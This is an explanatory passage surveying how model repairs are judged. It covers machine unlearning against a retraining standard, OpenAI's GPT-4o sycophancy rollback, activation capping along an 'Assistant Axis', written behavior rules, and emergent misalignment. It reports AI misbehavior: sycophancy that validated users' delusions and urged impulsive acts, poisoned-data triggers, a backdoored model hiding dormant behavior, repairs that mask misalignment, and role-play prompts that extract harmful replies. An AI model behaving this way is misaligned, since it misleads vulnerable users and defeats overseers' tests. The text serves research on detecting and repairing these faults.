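Better examples can fix a mixed direction, but they may not help with the later layers. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) tested this on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology, by making the traits' steering directions perpendicular so that none contained any part of another. Steering one trait still changed the others, and the adjustment could also weaken the intended effect.

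Another way to separate two traits is to change the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If the model stayed warm without making the extra mistakes, that would show that warmth and error are separate behaviors that ordinary text happens to link. If the mistakes remained, that would not prove the two are inseparable, because the examples might have been too few or too weak to break the link.

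If two scores measure the same behavior, a better method won't separate them, and the developer has to decide how much of that behavior to keep. If they measure different behaviors that share a cause, it makes sense to try other examples, another layer or a written prompt, and to add the second behavior to the list of things the repair must protect.

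## Retraining without the data as the standard for unlearning

Whether a lost ability counts as damage depends on what the repaired model should be like. Many unlearning researchers hold that an unlearned model should be nearly indistinguishable from a model trained on everything except the forget set, and they often call retraining the "gold standard". Like the Bayesian standard for edits, it defines a right answer that does not depend on what the developer hopes to keep. A correctly unlearned model may therefore have to get worse at something useful.

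### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D except F. Training involves chance, such as the random order of the examples, so Train(R) stands for all the models that training on R could produce, each with its own probability. Yoon and colleagues call unlearning exact if, for every D and F,

Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R)

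Hardly anyone can achieve this with a large model, so most researchers allow a small difference:

distance between Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(R) ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest acceptable distance, which one can measure between the models' weights or between their outputs. A common version, inspired by privacy research, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any event S, such as "the model answers 'Porto'",

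P_unlearned(S) ≤ e^ε · P_retrained(S) + δ
P_retrained(S) ≤ e^ε · P_unlearned(S) + δ

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and retrained models answer "Porto" half the time. Unlearned models must then give that answer between about 44% and 56% of the time. A method would fail if its models always or never gave that answer.

### How TOFU compares a model with its reference

A tester needs a retrained model to apply the standard. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) produces one with little compute by teaching models facts about 200 invented authors through fine-tuning alone. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on all the authors and another copy, the reference model, on only the authors to retain. The forget set covers the remaining 2, 10 or 20 authors, with 20 questions about each.

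One question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes, and the correct answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each correct answer and five false answers with similar wording, such as one that gives Montenegro's genre as romance. The truth ratio for a question is

truth ratio = average of P(false answer)^(1/n) / P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer concerned. The exponent keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A model that knows the answer should have a low ratio, and a model that cannot tell true from false should have a ratio near 1.

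Each question in the forget set gives one ratio for the unlearned model and one for the reference model. A two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two collections of ratios. For every value x, it takes the share of each model's ratios that are no larger than x, and finds the largest gap between those shares:

gap = max over x of |share_unlearned(x) − share_reference(x)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use it as their score for forgetting, so higher is better.

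With 20 authors in the forget set, a Llama-2-7B model trained on every author differed from the reference model with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Reference models trained on different shares of the authors were hard to tell apart, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99 on authors that neither model had seen. When Llama had to forget two authors, none of the four simple unlearning methods raised its p-value above 0.01. With larger forget sets, some models reached high p-values but were unusable, including one that ended an answer with "running running running".

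A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. With 20 authors (400 questions), a gap of about 0.10 brings the p-value below 0.05, but with two authors (40 questions) the gap has to reach about 0.30. A model that outputs gibberish may also pass, because it can assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers. Maini and colleagues therefore report a separate score for general usefulness. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the forgetting score also depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original answers or the paraphrases.

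Some recent work, such as *TULIP* (2026), still compares each unlearned model with a reference model. *KUDA* (2026) instead uses TOFU's questions with an absolute measure of forgetting, on which a higher score is always better. Yoon and colleagues object to this kind of scoring because a model can score well by refusing to answer, whereas a retrained model would still get some questions partly right.

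### Removing data and enforcing a policy

Yoon and colleagues distinguish removal defined by a dataset from removal defined by a policy. If a request names the exact documents to delete, the model should afterwards behave like one retrained without them. A policy instead describes what the model should not do, and retraining cannot determine what the policy leaves unspecified.

A developer might want a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, but it is unclear whether the model should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Someone has to decide what the model should forget, and WMDP tests removal defined by this kind of policy decision.

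Even a single benchmark can mix the two. MUSE compares an unlearned model with a retrained one to test for privacy leaks. But when it tests for memorized text, it scores less overlap with the original wording as better, regardless of how much overlap a retrained model would have.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal defined by a dataset, and to call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if researchers provided the right evidence for each. The qualified terms seem more realistic, since the broad use of "unlearning" is already common. More importantly, a paper that claims to remove the influence of data should compare its model with one that was never trained on that data.

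### Reasoning traces used without permission

The two kinds of removal differ most when a model has learned a general skill from the forget set, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. In their main example, a developer trains a model on reasoning traces (step-by-step mathematical solutions) written by another company's model. That company prohibits such use and later demands that the developer remove the traces' influence.

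A model can learn a lot from traces. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B solved 57.7% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on traces, but only 5.2% after training on the final answers alone. The gap may exaggerate how much of the skill came from the traces, because training on final answers alone can also teach a model to answer without working through the problem.

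After the demand, the developer could train the model to refuse every question that appeared in the traces. It would no longer reproduce any of the solutions, so a test limited to those questions would show perfect forgetting. But the model would still solve new problems with the skill it gained from the traces. Under the retraining standard, it must have no more of that skill than a model trained without the traces would have.

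Suppose the original model solves 58% of new problems, and a model retrained without the traces solves 20% of new problems and 20% of those in the traces. These figures and those for the three possible results below are invented.

| Result of unlearning | Trace problems solved | New problems solved | Usual scoring | Comparison with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of the trace problems | 0% | 58% | Complete success | Failure, because the skill remains |
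| Loss of the skill from the traces | 20% | 20% | Incomplete forgetting and 38 points of damage | Correct |
| Loss of nearly all mathematics | 0% | 5% | Complete forgetting and 53 points of damage | 15 points of damage on new problems |

The usual scoring rewards the model that kept the skill and penalizes the correct model twice. Whether this is appropriate depends on the request. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) made a model forget hazardous knowledge and counted lower scores on mathematics and science exams as damage. That is reasonable because a policy about weapons gives no reason to weaken the model's mathematics. If the request had been to remove the traces that taught the model to reason, some of that loss could have been correct.

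Under this standard, the unlearned model should also keep all of its skill in mathematics if the retrained model would have learned just as much from textbooks. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing the unlearned model on new kinds of problems and comparing its score with the reference model's. They also suggest a little further training to see whether the unlearned model recovers the skill in a way that the reference model does not.

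Poisoned data gives a less difficult example of a derived capability. An attacker may plant training examples that make a model misbehave whenever it sees a trigger phrase. This behavior is clearly unwanted, and retraining without the poisoned examples would remove it. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove it, even though the forget set contained exactly the poisoned examples.

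### Objections to the retraining standard

One objection to this standard is that retraining costs too much. Yoon and colleagues reply that a standard can be right even when nobody can check it directly. They suggest using the best available substitute and stating what it leaves out. A developer could repeat only the fine-tuning stage, use a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set, or run the comparison on a smaller model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses small models trained on filtered data as its gold standard. Small models are a weak substitute if the derived capability appears only in large ones.

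*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) uses data the model has never seen as a substitute for retraining. The method trains an image classifier to respond to forgotten images as it responds, on average, to unseen images of the same classes. This is a more sensible target than making the classifier wrong. The equivalent is harder to identify for a language model that has to forget a unique document.

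**The retrained model may make things up.** A model that never read about the author Carmen Montenegro may still name a genre for her, because it has learned to answer similar questions about other authors. Someone who requests deletion might prefer "I don't know" to a false statement. Yoon and colleagues accept that preference but regard made-up answers as an expected result of removing information. Training the model to admit ignorance may well be a good idea, but it adds a behavior that retraining alone would not produce.

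**The same information may survive elsewhere in the training data.** Georgiev, Park and colleagues note that even a perfectly unlearned model might produce the Harry Potter sentence "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more", because other books contain very similar text. Bogen and colleagues describe a stronger case, the image generator CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licenses, so the training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the data included people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognizable Mickey.

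*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) unlearned single examples from a language model and found that the model could often still answer questions about similar ones. If those similar examples are in the retain set, retraining without the unlearned examples would have the same result. Yoon and colleagues likewise reply that a model may use whatever it learned from retained data. This position is consistent, but it will not satisfy an artist who wants the model to stop producing the pictures.

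Bogen and colleagues think that many people who ask for unlearning really want to control what a model outputs. In a 2019 case about the right to be forgotten, the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Retraining without a person's data may not even prevent a model from disclosing information about them. If a model has trained on the records of many people who resemble a particular patient, and a user supplies that patient's age and address, the model might correctly infer a health condition without ever having seen the patient's own records.

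Hiding an output can also be the wrong remedy. If a company used someone's data without consent, that person may object to the training itself, whatever the model outputs. An output filter may even need to keep the information in order to recognize and block it. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is a legitimate and often sufficient goal. They ask only that developers test it as non-disclosure and not present it as evidence that the data's influence is gone.

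Retraining removes only the examples that somebody has identified, which is partly why Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks. A request to delete pictures of a woman might cover only her portraits, or also family photographs, or even pictures in which she walks past in the background. Each choice of forget set gives a different retrained model. Yoon and colleagues are right that retraining is an objective test once the forget set is fixed, but choosing that set may take as much judgment as writing a policy.

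### Separating required loss from damage

A comparison with the original model shows how much an ability declined. A retrained model makes it possible to divide that decline into two parts:

original − unlearned = (original − retrained) + (retrained − unlearned)

The first bracket is required loss, which retraining would also have caused. The second bracket is damage if it is positive, but if it is negative, the unlearned model has kept too much.

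In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) made this comparison for individual images, grouped by how closely they resembled the forget set. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and then had it forget half of the training images of couches. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
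|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 98.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 99.6% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 94.6% |
| Local teacher distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 99.4% |

The retrained model still recognized nearly half of the deleted couches because it had learned what couches look like from the others, so driving that figure to zero would have been a mistake. Gradient ascent left the figure too high, at 68.6%, and also made the model misclassify about a third of the couches it was supposed to keep. Its accuracy on those retained couches was 33.1 points below the retrained model's 99.7%, and that gap was damage because removing the data did not require it. A developer who checked only the accuracy on all retained images would have missed the damage, since that figure fell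 only to 98.6%.

Across the dataset, the gap from retraining grew with similarity to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich derive this pattern for a simple linear model that unlearns one example, x_f, by gradient ascent. The extra squared error on a retained example x_q is approximately proportional to

⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

where the brackets measure the overlap between the two examples' features. A retained example with an overlap of 0.8 would therefore suffer 16 times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.2.

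They blame the damage on the targets that algorithms use for the forget set. Random labeling, for example, trains the model to call a deleted couch a whale or a bicycle, which also worsens its predictions on similar couches. Their remedy, local teacher distillation, trains a small second network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then trains the main model to imitate that network's predictions on the deleted images. This took under four minutes, compared with about 26 for retraining. When the small network trained on randomly chosen retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, below the correct 47.4%.

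Georgiev and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a problem of missing targets. The correct level of error for each forgotten example is the level a retrained model would have on it. Examples reach their correct levels at different times during unlearning, so stopping at any point means the algorithm has gone too far on some and not far enough on others.

Dolgova and Stich studied only image classifiers, but the distinction between required loss and damage also matters for language models. Many unlearning tests for these models measure losses against the original model, so they count both together. For example, when unlearning biology makes a model worse at medicine, part of the loss may be required, as Shilov and colleagues' results suggest.

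### How much retrained models differ from one another

Training the same model twice on the same data can give different results, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, retrained models' accuracy on new couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Local teacher distillation scored 6.6 points below the retrained models' average, which could be partly due to chance. Gradient ascent scored 18.6 points below, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

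This variation also matters in court. Bogen and colleagues consider an artist who shows that a model retrained without a certain picture no longer draws anything like it. This does not prove that the picture was responsible, because a second model trained on exactly the original data might not have drawn anything similar either.

The model that undergoes unlearning varies too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 11 different seeds and unlearned the same classes from each. If Z is a score after unlearning and S is the seed used in training, then

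var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)]

Unlearning results can vary between trained models and between repeated attempts to unlearn from the same model. Researchers often start from one trained model and repeat only the unlearning, which cannot reveal the first kind of variation. The problem is worst for algorithms that involve no randomness. Repeated runs on one model give identical results, so these algorithms look perfectly reliable, but Lanyon and colleagues found that two of them were especially sensitive to the random seed used in training.

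The order of training stages has a similar effect. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets, placing the forget set at a different point in the sequence each time. They then applied the same unlearning to each model. The resulting change in accuracy on school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had just learned the forget set.

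For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes the differences between models with different training histories grow exponentially. If each step enlarged a difference by 10%, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Two such models would eventually be too far apart for both to match the same retrained model. Yu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that uses only the forget set, without information about the model's history, cannot guarantee a match with retraining.

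Giving each training order its own retrained reference would weaken the argument for short runs, and Yu and colleagues did not compare their language models with retrained ones. It would not help with long runs, because the gap between two fixed references stays the same while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. Their result does not cover algorithms that also train on the retain set, so a developer who wants to match retraining has good reason to use one. The developer should also retrain several small reference models, if possible, and measure how much they differ from one another before deciding that an unlearned model is too far from them.

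## Earlier versions, default characters and written rules as the standard for behavior

A model retrained without the offending data is rarely a usable standard for judging a habit such as flattery, because nobody can reliably identify the training examples that caused it. Developers have instead compared a misbehaving model with an earlier version of itself, with the character it normally plays, or with a written set of rules, though a model can match any of these and still have serious faults.

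### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

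The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, no single set of examples caused the problem, and there was no obvious forget set. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so OpenAI didn't first have to identify which ones mattered.

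Before releasing the update, OpenAI got good results from its standard evaluations of behavior and from an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

A rollback removes a fault only if the earlier version did not have it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI replaced its April update, which employees called HH, with the late-March version, GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company returned to GG anyway. An older version might have been less sycophantic, but it would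 have lacked the March update's gains in math, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

The restored model had other faults. OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases are a strong reason to test an earlier version before treating it as safe, though they do not show how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

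In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold, felt they had lost a friend, and wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman as saying that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake. By August 12 GPT-4o was available again to all paying users. Willison (2025) records Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

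OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13 (OpenAI, *Model release notes*). By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. That share may understate how many people preferred the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. One user wrote that every model can say "I love you", but only GPT-4o "made me feel it".

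OpenAI reports that these users valued GPT-4o's warmth, conversational style and help with creative ideas, so they were not necessarily asking for false agreement. A repair for flattery should probably protect those qualities, and later versions of ChatGPT let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Fortune also reports complaints about newer safeguards that discourage close relationships with the chatbot. Users and the company disagree about whether the behavior is a defect, and comparing it with an earlier version cannot resolve that disagreement.

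User approval was a poor guide throughout. People in the A/B test liked HH, but many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It added that a single default cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

### The Assistant Axis

When a model behaves well in most conversations and badly in a few, its developer may not need an older version as the standard, because the model's own normal behavior can serve instead. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from their usual helpful assistant character.

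1. They listed 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and wrote five prompts asking the model to play each one.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, and also answered them as itself.
3. An LLM judge identified the replies in which the model had actually taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over those replies to get one vector for each role.
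4. They subtracted the average role vector from the average activations of the default replies.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

v = average(default replies) − average(role-played replies)

Subtracting the averages of any two groups of replies will give some direction, so Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most from one another, without using the default replies. In all three models, this direction was similar to the one found by subtraction, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer, and the default assistant lay close to one end of it. The distinction between the assistant and other characters therefore seems to be important inside these models.

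The researchers tested when models leave their default character by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to their default assistant character. Conversations that resembled therapy or pressed a model about its own nature moved them away from it. In one of these conversations, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

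Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on how far the activations can move from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along the axis, and τ is the floor. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, capping moves an activation at position 3 up to 5 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. Ordinary steering would push both by the same amount. But Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average position of default replies, so capping probably also changes many replies that had nothing wrong with them.

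The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Even at the lowest rate, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% of replies harmful.

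Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same benchmarks, so the balance between safety and ability may look somewhat better than it would on new questions. They then tested the chosen setting on several separate conversations. In the one about delusions, the capped model hedged and encouraged healthier behavior. In another, it still offered emotional support but suggested that an isolated user seek contact with other people.

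Lu and colleagues offer some evidence that the default character should count as safe, at least for their three models. When they asked the harmful questions without assigning a role, the models gave harmful replies only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. In a further test on Qwen, replies near the assistant end of the axis were rarely followed by harmful ones. But the axis measures distance from the default, not harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives far more harmful replies.

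A model's default character is whatever the developer's training produced. The April version of GPT-4o flattered users in its ordinary replies, so capping along an Assistant Axis computed for that version would have held the model close to those replies, flattery included. Lu and colleagues warn that a default character can carry unwanted associations, and they treat building a good character and keeping a model in it as separate problems.

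Leaving the default can also be useful. Requests to write in a particular author's voice moved models away from the assistant end too. Danilov and colleagues built a similar direction for Gemma-3-4B-IT, which they used only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. They found signs that playing a character and telling a story partly rely on the same mechanisms. Capping might therefore make a model worse at fiction, and the four ability tests would not detect this.

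A prompt may sometimes be enough to correct drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organizations. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The coding conversations in Lu and colleagues' study showed only slight drift, perhaps because they were much shorter. In *ContextEcho*, a single anchoring prompt largely restored the intended manner. Unlike capping, adding a prompt does not require access to a model's activations, so users of commercial models can try it too.

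### Written rules and their interpretation

A written standard does not depend on any existing model, so an old version and a new one can both fail it. OpenAI's published standard, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave and, according to the company, "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. By that rule, both HH and GG were defective, though GG perhaps less so.

OpenAI nevertheless released HH, because it had a rule against sycophancy but no required test for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company made some of the rules testable. It revised the Spec to state more explicitly that a model should respect users' relationships with other people and should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. It then wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies. More than 170 clinicians helped by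 writing ideal answers, rating models' replies or giving advice.

Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and automated tests compared it with the previous GPT-5:

| Subject of the conversation | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Previous GPT-5, automated compliance score | Updated GPT-5, automated compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
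| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so these figures do not reflect ordinary use. But they suggest that GPT-4o would have been a poor standard for such conversations, whatever its users liked about it.

The clinicians did not always agree about which replies were desirable. Their rate of agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, which is less impressive than it sounds because people often agree by chance. Suppose that two clinicians each call 70% of replies desirable (an invented figure) and choose at random. They will agree on

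0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58% of replies. Agreement of 74% would then be well above chance but far from complete. A score of 97% against a written standard measures compliance with one interpretation of it, and in this case OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model to follow them and built the automated test.

The interpretation matters most where people want different things. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user and adds that it is there to supplement what people offer, not replace them. A clinician might approve of this reply, while someone who misses GPT-4o might find it condescending. Publishing the rule lets people criticize OpenAI's choice, but does not ensure that they will accept it.

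### Restoring a model after narrow bad training

Researchers can test restoration methods more cleanly when they cause the fault themselves and still have the original model. They can do this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

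Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measure the damage relative to the original model. For each unwanted behavior, they calculate

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

where the rates are the shares of replies that show the behavior after and before the narrow training. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every reply now shows the behavior. An increase from 10% to 28% gives a shift of 0.20, and so does an increase from 60% to 68%, because each uses up a fifth of the room that was left for the behavior to get worse.

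This formula makes it easier to compare behaviors that start at different rates, but it scores the original model as 0 even if that model has faults. This is a concern for deception, which the original models in this study already showed in 46% to 70% of the relevant replies. A repair that returned the shift to 0 would leave a model deceptive about as often as the original. The formula also measures improvement over the original model poorly. Eliminating a behavior scores −1.5 if its original rate was 60%, but only −0.11 if its original rate was 10%.

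In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) caused emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B by training it on subtly harmful medical answers. They also trained a second copy on good medical answers. This second copy is a better reference than the original model because it shows what ordinary medical training does.

They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active in the two copies. In all four models they studied, harmful training had strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features related to refusal and to being an assistant. They then steered the misaligned Llama toward a feature that activates on claims about being an assistant.

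| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good medical answers | 0.42% | 2.50% |
| Trained on harmful medical answers | 22.92% | 7.50% |
| Trained on harmful medical answers, then steered | 1.67% | Not reduced |

Each percentage comes from 240 answers, so the number of misaligned answers fell from 55 to 4, compared with 1 for the reference copy. With the reference copy's rate as the old rate in the shift formula, the shift fell from 0.226 to 0.013. By that measure the repair was almost complete. But steering did not reduce the share of incoherent answers, which harmful training had tripled, so the model did not fully return to the reference state.

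It was also hard to predict which feature would repair a model. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it when the researchers steered against them. Models trained on harmful answers about computer security were harder to repair than those trained on harmful medical answers. Random features almost never caused coherent misalignment, which shows that the chosen features were special in that respect. A similar comparison for repairs would help show whether the assistant feature was needed or whether steering with many other features would have worked too.

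Another remedy is to continue training the damaged model on correct answers. OpenAI did this with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell to 0%, so the damage looked shallow and easy to undo.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples and did not return in the final stage. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the final stage could make the model misaligned again.

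At least part of the apparent recovery was therefore due to the length of the answers, though it is unclear how much. The paper's abstract reports that rapid realignment largely disappeared after this correction, but the detailed results still describe the model realigning soon afterwards. It is clearer that the recovered model had not become resistant to further bad training. The study used one model, so it does not overturn OpenAI's result with GPT-4o, but anyone who repeats that experiment should match the good and bad examples for length.

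**Using the original model as the judge.** Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, combines an earlier version with a very short written rule. While a model trains on a task, it also checks whether its motive, reasoning and result are ethical. When it decides that they are not, it writes an ethical alternative. Training then minimizes

L = L_task + 0.1 · L_preference

The first term trains the model on the task. The second makes the ethical alternative more likely and the original answer less likely than they are under a frozen copy of the starting model.

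Kolář trained Qwen3-4B to write code that cheats. After training, the model's average alignment score was 91 out of 100 with the extra term and 85 without it, and it learned to cheat about equally well either way. It made little difference whether the rule told the model to consider Asimov's laws of robotics, what Jesus would do or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The effect probably came mostly from the starting model's existing sense of ethics.

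The method therefore assumes that the starting model is ethical, as Kolář acknowledges. This assumption limited the method on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to hide a bad behavior until a trigger activated it. While the behavior was dormant, the model passed the ethical checks, and the method found nothing to correct. Once the trigger activated the behavior, the method detected and reduced it. Domingues and colleagues likewise cite evidence that some treatments for emergent misalignment hide it, leaving a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

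### What makes a baseline safe to use

A developer should choose the baseline, and decide how to compare a model with it, before seeing the results. When OpenAI was deciding whether to release HH, the model's metrics were good but some expert testers had doubts, and the company had no rule for which should take priority. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good. A developer's comparison plan should also include matching examples for features such as length, because Rao and colleagues' first result changed once they did so.

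The developer also has to be able to obtain the baseline. OpenAI could restore GG within a day because it still had the model. Vetter and colleagues' reference copy was easy to make because it took only a second round of fine-tuning on good answers. Written rules may describe a model that nobody has built yet, so developers need example replies and test conversations before they can measure a repair against the rules.

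Whichever standard the developer chooses needs to be tested for faults, including ones nobody has complained about yet. A test for sycophancy would probably have found it in GG. Finding the dormant behavior in Kolář's experiment would have required a search for triggers. Tests also need to cover long conversations. A psychiatrist quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

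The comparison should cover more than the trait under repair. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured the shift in each of eight unwanted behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They also gave each model the usual short test, which produces a single misalignment rate. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on that test, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in the shift for at least one behavior. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the short test but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Their benchmark also tracks ability, coherence and refusals, so that an incoherent model isn't mistaken for a safer one.

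Finally, the developer should be able to undo the repair. Anyone running the model can switch off capping or steering. A developer who repairs a model by fine-tuning should keep a copy of the original, because a second round of fine-tuning may not restore everything the first one altered. Users of a commercial chatbot depend on the company to bring back an earlier version. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days in August 2025 for users who preferred it, but in 2026 it gave them 15 days' notice before removing the model from ChatGPT.
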